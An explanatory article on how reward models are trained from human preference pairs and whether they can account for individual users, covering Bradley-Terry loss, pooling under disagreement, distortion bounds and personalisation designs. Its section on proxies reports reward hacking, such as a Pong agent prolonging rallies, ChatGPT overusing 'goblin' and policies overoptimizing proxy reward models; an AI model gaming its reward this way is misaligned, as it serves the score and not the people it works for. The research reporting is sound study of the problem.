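# Reward models as stand-ins for human preference: can they take account of who the user is?

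## What is a reward model, and how is it trained on human choices?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives an answer a score meant to predict how much people would prefer it. Developers use reward models in the later stages of building a chatbot. A language model's first training teaches it to continue almost any text, but not to answer requests well, so developers need a way to tell which of its answers are better. An automatic check can do this for a sum or a piece of code, but not for a condolence letter or advice about changing jobs, so for those developers rely on people's judgement. The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and a training algorithm then adjusts the policy, the language model that writes the answers, so that its answers score higher.

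People could in principle do all the scoring themselves, but reinforcement learning works by trial and error over an enormous number of attempts. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) judged direct human scoring far too expensive for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. In their experiments with Atari games and simulated robots, contractors watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better one, which took three to five seconds. A neural network fitted to those choices supplied the reward for everything the contractors never saw, so people judged less than 1% of what the system did. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, although nobody had written a reward function for the task.

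The same experiments show why reward models are trained on choices between two options rather than on scores. Christiano and colleagues found that people give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent absolute scores. Training the reward model on comparisons also worked much better than training it on scores in the robot tasks, though neither was consistently better in the Atari games.

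Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3 across a wide range of written tasks. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, which the team used to fine-tune GPT-3. The contractors then ranked answers from the fine-tuned model. The team fitted a reward model to these rankings and used reinforcement learning to train the fine-tuned model to produce answers that the reward model scored higher. Evaluators preferred the answers of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

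### From a choice to a loss

The basic unit of training data is the preference pair, two answers to one prompt, labeled to show which one a person chose. Ouyang and colleagues used 33,000 prompts, some from OpenAI customers and some written by the contractors. To save time, they had a contractor rank between four and nine answers at once. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each ranking gave them between 6 and 36. Pairs from one ranking overlap heavily, and when the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass. They fixed this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same training step.

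The reward model itself usually starts out as a language model. The developer removes the last layer, which turns the network's internal representation into probabilities for the next word, and puts a scoring head in its place. This is a small linear layer that outputs one number. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, write the score as

r(x, y) = v · e(x, y)

where x is the prompt, y the answer, e(x, y) the vector that the language model computes for the two together, and v the weights of the scoring head. The vector usually comes from the final token, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, since that is the position at which the network has processed the whole text.

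Nobody ever tells the reward model what the right number is. The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the difference between two scores into a probability that one answer is preferred:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Christiano and colleagues compare the formula to the Elo ratings of chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other. Economists know it as the binary logit model of choice (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026). Training adjusts the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible under the formula. It does this by minimising the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the observed choice, averaged over all pairs.

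Suppose answer A scores 2.0 and answer B scores 1.0. The difference is 1.0, so the formula gives 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or a 73% chance that a person picks A. If the person picks A, the loss is −ln 0.73, about 0.31. If the person picks B, which had a 27% chance, the loss is about 1.31. Two equal scores would give a loss of 0.69 either way. After each pair, the algorithm raises the score of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The size of the change is proportional to the probability the formula gave the rejected answer, which is 0.27 if the person picked A and 0.73 if they picked B, so surprising choices change the scores most.

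Only the difference between two scores matters in training. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same 73% and the same loss as scores of 2 and 1, and adding any constant to the scores of all answers to a given prompt changes neither. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes the training as logistic regression on score differences and warns against reading a raw score as an absolute measure of worth. A poem that scores 2.0 is not necessarily a better answer to its prompt than a reply to a tax question that scores 1.0. Ouyang and colleagues had to set the zero point themselves, by shifting the scores so that the example answers the contractors had written averaged 0.

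The formula also assumes that as the gap between two scores grows, the chance that a rater picks the higher-scoring option approaches 100%. Real raters sometimes make mistakes even in obvious cases, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random.

### Scalar and generative reward models

A model with a scoring head is called a scalar reward model because it gives each answer a single number. Such models are still used at large scale. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes one with 72 billion parameters, built on the open model Qwen2.5 and trained on human preference pairs with the loss above. A single pass over the data gave the best results.

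A generative reward model is a language model that judges answers by writing a verdict, often with reasons. It typically reads the prompt and both answers, then names the better one. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained two versions to judge short stories. One outputs only the letter A or B and learns from labelled examples, much as a scalar model does. The other writes its reasoning before the letter and is trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward when its verdict matches the label. The second method raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 60.0% to 83.2%.

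Because its input is ordinary text, a generative reward model can also take a rubric, a list of the points that a good answer should cover. Smaller models often apply rubrics badly, so *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains the judge first. Several frontier models grade sample answers on each criterion, and the judge earns reward for reproducing their median grade. A generative judge's verdict can also depend on which answer comes first, so Raychev and colleagues ran every pair in both orders and dropped those where the two verdicts cancelled out.

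Some developers have given up scalar reward models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek's technical report on its model of that name, describes using simple rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify, and a generative reward model with rubrics for the rest. The policy itself serves as the generative reward model, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its writing. DeepSeek reports needing only a small set of human annotations. Some training pipelines therefore use fewer human choices, and their judgements depend more on what the language model has already learned.

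### What the score is for

The standard test of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which it ranks the chosen answer higher. Guessing gives 50%. Ouyang and colleagues measured 72.4% for contractors whose choices were in the training data and 69.6% for other contractors. Both figures are close to the rate at which the contractors agreed with each other, about 73%.

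A trained reward model's scores can steer a policy in two main ways. The simpler is Best-of-N, which samples N answers from the policy and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. The policy doesn't change, but it has to generate N answers for every one the user reads.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely next time. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares the reward model's role to that of the environment in ordinary reinforcement learning, the part a game's own scoring would play. Ouyang and colleagues did not maximise the bare score. They maximised

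r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

where π is the policy in training, π₀ the policy before reinforcement learning, and β a constant. The second term is a fine for drifting away from the starting point. Its average, leaving out β, is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and researchers use it to express how hard a policy has been optimised. For Best-of-N it has a simple formula, log N − (N−1)/N, which comes to about 1.8 for N = 16 and about 10 for N = 60,000.

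### In what sense the score is a proxy

The penalty is there because the score only predicts the choices of particular raters on particular prompts, which is not what anyone actually wants. Ouyang and colleagues' raters were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, paid to follow instructions written by OpenAI's researchers. They judged answers to prompts from customers, who had come off a waiting list seeded with OpenAI's own employees, and had to work out what each customer had meant. Raters may also mistake a longer answer for a more helpful one, or reward confidence when the answer is wrong, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns, and the loss treats these choices like any others.

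Small errors in a reward model's scores do little harm when the scores only rank a handful of ordinary answers. They can do more harm under optimisation, which searches for high-scoring answers and can find ones that the reward model overrates. Reward hacking means raising the reward model's score without making the answer better for people. Christiano and colleagues saw an early case in the game Pong. When they collected human comparisons only at the start of training, the learned reward captured just part of the game, and the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to very long rallies.

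In a recent case, ChatGPT began to mention goblins often in its answers. OpenAI traced this to a reward signal that scored answers containing words like "goblin" and "gremlin" above otherwise similar ones, according to Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us*. The mentions were most common in answers to users who had picked a "Nerdy" personality, but they spread to other users as well. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that the company retired the personality and removed the signal, but too late for GPT-5.5, which had already started training.

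How far can one push before this sets in? Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, answered with an experiment that would have cost too much with human raters. They let one large reward model, the "gold" model, play the part of the humans. It labelled 100,000 preference pairs, smaller proxy reward models learned from those labels, and the team then optimised policies against the proxies while tracking the gold score. The gold score first rose and then fell. For Best-of-N the curve followed

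R = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are constants fitted to each proxy (this β has nothing to do with the one above). The gain is greatest at d = α/2β. Past d = α/β the policy is worse than it was before any optimisation. Random noise of a well-behaved kind would not produce the fall, they argue, since it would only make the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score. More training data raised the gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies barely improved on chance. Few individual users would ever supply that many. The KL fine did not help as much as one might hope: in this set-up it acted like stopping early, and bought no extra quality for a given amount of drift.

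Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the attainable gain depends on the number of comparisons, M, and the permitted divergence, K. The gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), so the smaller of log M and K sets the limit. A developer should therefore let K grow only with the logarithm of M, because optimising harder than that risks exploiting the proxy's errors. The paper's experiments ranged from 600 comparisons to 300,000, a 500-fold increase that raised √log M by about 40%.

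Story-writing experiments by Raychev and colleagues give good evidence that accuracy on a fixed set of pairs can mislead developers about which reward model is safest to optimise against. Judges that reasoned before their verdict were more accurate at every size than judges that gave only a letter. Yet the letter-only judges trained the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons, based on the peak rating from a larger reference judge. With 4-billion-parameter judges and policies, the policy trained by the reasoning judge peaked at 803 rating points and fell to 501 by the end of the run, while the one trained by the letter-only judge peaked at 961. The results are weak evidence against reasoning itself, because the two kinds of judge also differed in training method, and the reference judge was itself a model that had learned from Reddit votes.

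### What the training data leave out

A standard preference pair records a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer, but nothing about the person who asked. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) say of reward models in general, in *Personalized RewardBench*, that developers train them on prompts and answers alone, without users' histories. The result is a pooled reward model, which is fitted to everyone's choices together and gives a particular answer to a prompt the same score whoever is asking.

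A personalised reward model takes a further input z, information about the user, and its score becomes r(x, y | z). The loss stays as it was, as Wang and colleagues show, with the new score in place of the old. What z contains varies a good deal:

- traits, such as age, country or occupation
- a written description of the person, or preferences the person has stated
- a history of queries; Ma and colleagues retrieve the ten past items that bear most on the new question
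- past preference pairs, meaning earlier prompts with the answers this user chose and rejected
- a rubric for this user and this question, which in the test data of Ma and colleagues has about five points

The first three inputs together are usually called a user profile. The reward model has to infer much more from some inputs than from others. A rubric lists what to look for, while a user's old questions about gardening give only weak evidence of how they would like a question about divorce answered.

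The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the difference between the two answers' rewards, so user information z can change a predicted choice only by changing that difference. A reward model can learn how to use z this way only from choices that come with some record of the user. Standard training data have no such record, so if a scalar reward model is first given a user profile in deployment, training has never corrected its mistakes in interpreting profiles.

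## What does a reward model learn when people disagree, and what could a profile add?

Suppose a reward model has to score a short and a long answer to the same prompt. Sixty per cent of its users prefer the short answer, and each picks it with probability 0.85. The other 40% prefer the long answer, and each picks it with probability 0.99. The training data include everyone's choices but don't show who belongs to which group.

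Across all users, the short answer wins 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.514 of the comparisons. A pooled reward model can learn only this rate about the pair. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, it corresponds to a score gap of ln(0.514/0.486), about 0.06, in favour of the short answer. The model treats the two answers as nearly equal, although every user has a clear favourite. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes the same effect with a formal and a casual answer. When two users want opposite things, the shared scores are nearly equal and suit neither user.

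The small gap also favours the wrong answer if the developer wants the one with the higher average utility, or worth to users. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the difference in utility between two answers is the log-odds of a person's choice. That is ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73 in favour of the short answer for the majority, and ln(0.99/0.01) = 4.60 in favour of the long answer for the minority. The mean is 0.6 × 1.73 − 0.4 × 4.60, about −0.80, which favours the long answer. This calculation assumes that people who choose more consistently also care more, but somebody might pick the long answer 99 times in 100 because the difference is easy to spot, and still not mind much which one they get.

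Pooling limits accuracy as well. A pooled model has to predict the same choice for everyone, so it can match at most 51% of these choices. A model that knows the user's group can match 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.99, or 91%. Its average loss is 0.28, compared with 0.69 for the pooled model, which is the value for a coin flip. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) compares preference prediction to a game, and personalisation to a rule change that lets the player learn who the user is before picking an answer.

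Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that some developers take a majority vote among several raters before training. With enough raters, every vote on this pair would favor "short". Training would then keep widening a gap that is 0.06 when estimated from the individual choices.

Real disagreements are often milder than this. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, looked at five prolific annotators who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. At least one of them dissented on 49% of the pairs, but the majority's choice matched each annotator's choice 81% to 87% of the time. Dong and colleagues argue that personalisation can improve a pooled model's accuracy only up to the consistency of each person's own choices, which they think probably doesn't exceed 90%. On those summaries, then, even perfect knowledge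 of the user could add only about three to nine points to a model that always predicted the majority's choice. In a synthetic dataset built from opposed preferences, the majority's choice matched individual users only 51% to 59% of the time, much as in the 60/40 example.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call anything that influences a choice but is not an input to the reward model "hidden context". In the 60/40 example, it is the user's group. It can also be the day of the week, a lapse of attention, or the instructions a rater was following. They give the example of a chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. A minority badly need the information.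 The pooled reward model learns to give lower scores to responses that include it, because the loss counts choices and the data don't record how much each choice matters to the person making it.

Their main theorem shows that a pooled model in such cases ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the answer to a randomly drawn alternative. (The name comes from an 18th-century voting rule.) Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. When the loss is at its minimum, changing any one answer's score cannot reduce it. This is true only when the answer's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equals its actual average win rate. The predicted win rate rises with the score, so the answer with the higher Borda count must have the higher score.

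The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, opponents drawn at random, and a model that can give each answer any score independently of the rest. Real reward models share their parameters across all answers, and this can break even basic guarantees. Halpern and colleagues describe a result showing that, when a model trains only a linear scoring head on fixed features, minimizing the loss can rank one answer below another even though every rater prefers the first. The Borda count is therefore the idealized result of pooled training, and a real model may depart from it.

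The Borda count follows the majority when there are two answers, but with more it favours answers that do fairly well against all the others. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) imagine three equally common types of reader: one strongly prefers long summaries, one strongly prefers short ones, and one slightly prefers medium length. The medium summary has the lowest average utility, 1 against 1.33 for the others, but it beats each of them in 50.3% of comparisons and gets the highest score. However, a rule that gives strong preferences their full weight can let a few people with extreme preferences dominate, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous. They also note that raters can gain by misreporting their preferences under Borda count.

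The ranking also depends on which answers the developer happened to sample, which is harder to defend. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, raising one answer's share of the sampled alternatives from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two, although nobody has changed their mind. They also estimated the utilities of different political groups from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often each option came up could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions, and the top choice for 136. This shows that the problem can arise with realistic disagreements, but because these are multiple-choice survey questions, it doesn't show how often the problem affects chatbot answers.

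Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that pooling does no harm if each person's departures from the average utility behave like independent noise with the same distribution for every answer. The pooled model then ranks answers in the same order as average utility does. Ordinary carelessness may fit that description, but a split like the one between the short-answer and long-answer groups doesn't.

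More anonymous data can't solve the problem either. If the 60/40 population were replaced with identical users who each pick the short answer 51.4% of the time, the training data would look exactly the same, but the short answer would now have the higher average utility, by 0.06. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data. They assumed that people always choose the answer with the higher utility, and Shirali and colleagues extended the result to any model in which the probability of a choice varies smoothly with the utility gap. Both results concern the general case, and extra assumptions can make the order recoverable.

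*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) makes one such assumption, that disagreement is symmetric around the average. The majority then always prefers the answer with the higher average utility. Standard training can still go wrong, because it gives less weight to people with strong preferences. The paper shows that if the reward model is linear in its features and feature differences are normally distributed, each person's weight is proportional to the variance of that person's choices. In the 60/40 example, this variance is 0.13 for a majority user and 0.01 for a minority user. The paper replaces the usual loss with one that depends only on whether the model picks the right answer. In simulations with AI-generated personas modelled on real users, this cut disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%. It wouldn't fix the 60/40 case, where disagreement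 is not symmetric and the majority prefers the answer with the lower average utility.

The effect of hidden context can be measured in real preference data. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They trained reward models to output a range of possible scores for each answer, then measured how much of the variation in scores the prompt and answer could explain. In one version of the method, they explained 89% for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of a set of jailbreak prompts (requests meant to trick a chatbot into misbehaving), compared with 4% when trained on the harmlessness data alone. Scoring each answer by the bottom of its range reduced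 the rate to 13% in the better of two versions. The hidden context here was the labelling instruction, so the experiment provides little evidence about how much individual tastes matter.

### How much can pooling cost?

The impossibility results don't show how much average utility users could lose. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this loss as distortion, which is the best average utility any single policy could achieve divided by the average utility of the trained policy. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and a distortion of 2 means users get half the average utility they could have had.

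Their analysis takes one prompt and gives every user a utility between 0 and 1 for each answer. Each user's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with the utility gap multiplied by a constant η that sets how reliably people choose what they prefer. At η = 4, for example, a person picks a perfect answer over a worthless one 98% of the time. If each user supplies one comparison, then no method, even with unlimited users, can guarantee a distortion below

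(η/2) · (1 + e^−η) / (1 − e^−η)

At η = 4 this comes to about 2.1.

The proof constructs a population in which anonymous data cannot identify the best answer. A small minority gets utility 1 from one special answer and 0 from the rest. Everyone else gets a tiny utility from every answer except the special one. With the right group sizes, each answer wins exactly half its comparisons against every other, so no method can find the special answer from these data, even though it has by far the highest average utility when η is large.

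Standard RLHF has a weaker guarantee than this. Gölz and colleagues show that, with no limit on how far the policy can move from its starting point, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of the expression above, or 4.3 at η = 4. For large η, its worst-case distortion is at least about η, roughly twice the best possible. Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a policy that no other policy beats in head-to-head comparisons, achieves the best possible distortion exactly.

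RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with η once there is a limit on how far the policy may drift. This happens when most training comparisons involve an answer that the starting policy almost never writes. The reward model fits those comparisons well at the expense of the rare comparison between two other answers, which are the two the policy has to choose between.

Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, traced the exponential growth to this mismatch. They proved that a version of RLHF that clips extreme rewards has distortion within a constant factor of the best possible when the comparisons come from the same distribution as the starting policy's answers. In their lay summary, they conclude that RLHF doesn't usually break down just because users differ. That seems the fairer reading for a developer who collects comparisons on the model's own answers.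 Both papers prove worst-case guarantees, so neither shows how much utility a typical chatbot loses.

### What information about the user can add

All these bounds apply to a policy that treats everyone alike. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, study what changes when the policy is told which groups a user belongs to. Suppose there are two equally common types of user who prefer opposite answers, and each user gets utility 1 from the preferred answer and 0 from the other. Any policy that treats both types alike gives an average utility of 0.5, while one that can tell them apart can give everyone 1.

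The benefit depends on how well group membership predicts preferences. If it doesn't predict them at all, the lower bound proved by Gölz and colleagues still applies in full, however many groups there are. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite answer, and the drift limit allows the policy to give it, distortion for that group approaches 1 as more comparisons are collected.

Brodkey and colleagues tested this on 3,369 people who had each rated four coffees. They used the ratings to simulate one comparison per person, trained policies on these comparisons, and measured how well each policy served people it had not seen. The overlapping groups were based on age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. For the worst-served group, distortion averaged 1.08 with group information and 1.28 under Nash learning without it. But picking coffees at random scored 1.12,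 better than Nash learning, because training on everyone's choices together raised average welfare but made several groups worse off. The researchers also chose the groups partly by looking at a reserved sample of the ratings. The study is good evidence that group information can protect subgroups, but weaker evidence that details in an ordinary user profile would.

Some of the benefit requires only a record of which choices came from the same person, without any personal details. Suppose each person judges the short and long answers twice, independently. In the 60/40 population, 0.6 × 0.85² + 0.4 × 0.01², or 43%, pick the short answer both times. If all users were identical and picked it 51.4% of the time, only 26% would pick it both times. The repeated choices distinguish two populations that look identical in anonymous data. Shirali and colleagues use linked choices in this way to estimate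 how much people disagree about a pair of answers and to correct training for that disagreement. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some conditions on the form of people's preferences, two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of user types.

Knowing the distribution helps a developer choose one policy for everyone, but a reward model also needs information about a new user to identify which group they belong to.

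### Which part of the score can be personal?

Write the score of a personalised reward model as r(x, y, u), where u is the information about the user (the z of the previous section). It then splits into three parts:

r(x, y, u) = g(x, y) + b(x, u) + h(x, y, u)

- g is the answer's average score over all users.
- b is the amount by which this user's scores for this prompt, averaged over answers, lie above or below everyone's average.
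- h is the rest: how much higher or lower this answer scores for this user than g and b together would predict.

The split works for any score, once one has fixed the users and answers to average over. Now compare answers A and B under the same profile:

r(x, A, u) − r(x, B, u) = [g(x, A) − g(x, B)] + [h(x, A, u) − h(x, B, u)]

The term b cancels in the difference because it is the same for both answers. Training uses only this difference, so b does not affect the loss, pairwise accuracy or the ranking of the answers. *Poolwise* (2026) gives the general argument for any amount that is constant across the answers to a prompt.

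Pairwise training therefore leaves b undetermined, and it may not stay at zero. A neural network computes all three parts with the same weights, so b can shift as a side effect while training adjusts g and h, and nothing in the loss corrects the shift. Training on numerical ratings would determine b, since predictions that are too high for every answer would then increase the loss. But b would also include people's habits with the rating scale, such as a generous user's tendency to give everything a nine.

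Since g is the same for everyone, only h can make the winning answer differ between users. In the 60/40 example, a model that has learned each group's preferences correctly has a g gap of −0.80, favouring the long answer. For the majority, h adds 2.53 in favour of the short answer, giving the correct total of 1.73. For the minority, h adds 3.80 in favour of the long answer, for a total of 4.60. A pooled model would learn a different score from g, with a gap of 0.06 in favour of the short answer. Shirali and colleagues therefore suggest that a developer who wants one policy for everybody should, given enough data, train personalised reward models and average them.

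A reward model can receive a profile and still fail to learn the right h. The table shows what some of these failures would look like in the 60/40 example. Positive gaps favour the short answer.

| What the model has learned | Gap for majority users | Gap for minority users | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct h | +1.73 | −4.60 | 91% |
| h near zero | +0.06 | +0.06 | 51% |
| h with the groups confused | −4.60 | +1.73 | 9% |
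| b changes, h near zero | +0.06 | +0.06 | 51% |

If h is near zero, the model ignores the profile and behaves like a pooled model. This can happen because the profile contains nothing relevant or because training didn't reward using it. An h that is too small can also leave the verdict unchanged. If the model had the correct g but only a quarter of the correct h, the gap for majority users would move from −0.80 to about −0.16. The score would be closer to their preference, but the model would still pick the wrong answer for 60% of users.

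If h is large but unrelated to what the person wants, the model misuses the profile. For example, it might learn that lawyers like long answers and apply this to a lawyer who doesn't. In the extreme case in the table, where the model confuses the two groups, its accuracy drops to 9%, far below what it would get by ignoring the profile. A swap test, which changes only the user information, can detect that h is not zero, but checking whether h is right requires the choices of the person the profile describes.

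A change in b is easy to mistake for personalisation. Suppose an answer's score rises from 1.2 to 2.7 when the profile says that the user is a nurse. If the scores of all other answers to the prompt also rise by 1.5, the profile has not changed which answer the model prefers. An experimenter who looks at only one answer's score will still see a strong effect. To test whether h has changed, the experimenter needs to compare the gap between two answers' scores under one profile with the gap under another.

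The value of b doesn't affect which answer is best for one user. Best-of-N picks the same answer whatever b is, and the best policy under reinforcement learning also stays the same, because the policy chooses the answer and can't change the user. Adding up several users' scores to choose one answer for all of them also gives the same result, since their b terms add the same total to every answer. But b can change the result if the goal is to maximize the lowest score among those users, because b can determine whose score is lowest.

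The same problem arises whenever a developer compares scores across users or sets one threshold for everyone. If a system sent every answer scoring below zero to a human reviewer, users with a low b would have many good answers held back, and users with a high b would receive bad ones unchecked. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that developers who use Bradley-Terry scores for routing or safety checks need a separate calibration step. With personalised scores, that calibration would have to hold for each kind of user. Developers would also face this problem if they compared average scores between groups to see who gets worse service, or kept only the highest-scoring answers from many users as training data.

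Differences in reward scale can also cause trouble. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) reports that the size of learned rewards can vary greatly from user to user, which makes it harder to train one policy for all of them. Unlike b, a difference in scale changes the gaps between the rewards for different answers. It doesn't change how each user's answers are ranked, but it gives the users with the widest gaps more influence over a shared policy.

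## How can information about a user be fed to a reward model?

User information can enter a reward model as text in its input, as numbers that it combines with its representation of the answer, or as changes to its own weights. The designs also differ in what a new user has to supply. Some work from a user profile or ordinary conversations, while others need preference pairs that show which answer the user picked.

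The experiments repeatedly use two sources of real users' choices, PRISM and Chatbot Arena. PRISM is a dataset of conversations between about 1,500 people from 75 countries and some 20 language models, with the users' ratings of the answers and a survey about themselves and what they want from a chatbot. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) filters both into PersonalRewardBench, a benchmark of about 850 users. The median user has 7 preference pairs in the Chatbot Arena part and 22 in the PRISM part. The benchmark includes only pairs on which five language-model judges disagreed, which is part of the reason an untrained judge scores close to 50%.

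Other experiments use simulated users. Two common tests come from UltraFeedback, a collection of answers with AI-written ratings for several qualities. In the two-quality test, each simulated user chooses answers based on either helpfulness or honesty. In the four-quality test, users value different subsets of helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following.

### A profile in the prompt

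The simplest design puts the user profile into the input, next to the prompt and the answers. A generative reward model can use the profile without further training, and a new user gets personalized scores as soon as a profile exists. The only overhead is a longer input.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured in *P-GenRM* how much different kinds of profile help such a judge. They gave OpenAI's o3 model pairs of answers from PRISM and asked it to score them for the user. With no user information, its scores matched the user's choice 62.4% of the time. A self-description raised this to 63.2%, demographic details to 63.3%, the user's own weights for qualities such as fluency and factuality to 63.6%, and a written instruction on how the chatbot should behave to 64.2%. Combining the weights, the instruction and a persona inferred by the judge gave 66.2%. The single items differ so little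 that their order could be noise, since the team used 15% of the dataset and gave no margins of error for these results.

Demographic details seem to help little in other tests too. Ryan and colleagues added them to the prompts of three Llama models on the PRISM part of their benchmark. The 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 51.7% to 55.0%, but the 70-billion-parameter model's went from 54.4% to 53.9%, a change within the margin of error.

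In *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback*, Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025) show that a scalar reward model can learn to use a profile that states the user's relevant preferences. They trained a half-billion-parameter model on inputs that included a true sentence about the user, such as that the user prefers helpfulness and honesty. It reached 70.6% on the four-quality test, compared with 53.5% for a pooled model. This is a favourable case because the sentence states the rule that produced the labels. If a profile gave only a person's age and job, the reward model would have to infer the rule.

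### Past choices in the prompt

Many people find it easier to choose between two answers than to say what they want from one. A developer can put a user's past preference pairs in the input, with each answer marked as chosen or rejected, and let the reward model infer the pattern. Researchers call this in-context learning. The model's weights stay the same for a new user, who only has to supply some pairs. But ten past pairs with 300-word answers add 6,000 words to the input, which the model has to process along with each new answer.

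Zhang and colleagues found that past pairs raised the score of an untrained Llama judge with 8 billion parameters from 56.4% to 58.5% on the Chatbot Arena part of the benchmark and from 52.0% to 56.2% on PRISM. Nam and colleagues trained a scalar reward model on such inputs, and it scored 59.6% on the two-quality test, compared with 58.1% for a pooled model. On Pets, an easier test they built in which half the users like to read about dogs and half about cats, the same design scored 100%, but it scored 72.5% when the new users liked birds or rabbits instead. The model had apparently learned something about cats and dogs as well as how to read a preference from past choices. Wang and colleagues suspected something similar when they reversed the labels on the past pairs and most predictions stayed the same.

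### Summaries and personas

A summary of a user's preferences is shorter than a list of the answer pairs they judged, and the user can read it. But it is hard to know whether the summary is right, because a user who picked a short, funny, accurate answer over a long, dull, mistaken one might care about any of those differences.

SynthesizeMe, the method of Ryan and colleagues, checks its explanations against the user's other choices. It works from about 5 to 15 pairs per user, some of which it sets aside for checking, and proceeds in three steps:

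1. A language model reads past pairs without their labels, predicts the user's choice in each and gives its reasons. The method discards the reasons behind wrong predictions. It repeats this ten times on random subsets of the pairs and keeps the set of reasons that best helps to predict the choices set aside.
2. The language model turns those reasons into a short persona.
3. With the persona in the input, the method runs ten more trials to find the past pairs that are most useful as examples.

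The persona and the examples then go into the judge's prompt. Each new user requires many language-model calls, but only once, and the resulting text also works with other judges. Testing the reasons on pairs that were set aside is a weak check when there are few pairs. If the method sets aside four pairs and tests ten sets of reasons that each guess at random, the chance that at least one set gets all four right is 1 − (15/16)¹⁰, or 48%.

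With a 70-billion-parameter judge, SynthesizeMe raised accuracy on the Chatbot Arena part from 56.7% to 62.0%. The persona doesn't seem to have caused the gain, since the examples alone also gave 62.0% and the persona alone gave 53.7%. With the 8-billion-parameter judge, the persona alone raised accuracy from 53.7% to 59.2%, and adding examples raised it to 61.6%. These figures have margins of error of about four points. For a scalar reward model trained with the personas in its input, the gains over a pooled model were within the margin of error.

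Ryan and colleagues also compared the personas with what PRISM users had said they wanted from a chatbot. Another language model judged 56% of the largest model's personas a strong match for the right user's statement, but it also judged 46% to 47% a strong match for a random user's statement. This suggests that much of the personas' content is generic.

PLUS, the method of Nam and colleagues, trains the summariser instead. One language model reads the user's past conversations and writes a summary z, and a scalar reward model reads z along with the prompt and answer. The reward model trains with the usual loss. The summariser trains by reinforcement learning, and its reward for a summary is

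log P(the answer the user chose wins | z)

as the current reward model computes it. If a vague summary leads the reward model to give the user's actual choice a 55% chance, the summariser earns ln 0.55, or −0.60. A summary that raises the chance to 80% earns −0.22. The two models take turns, so the summariser learns what the reward model can use, and the reward model learns to use what the summariser writes.

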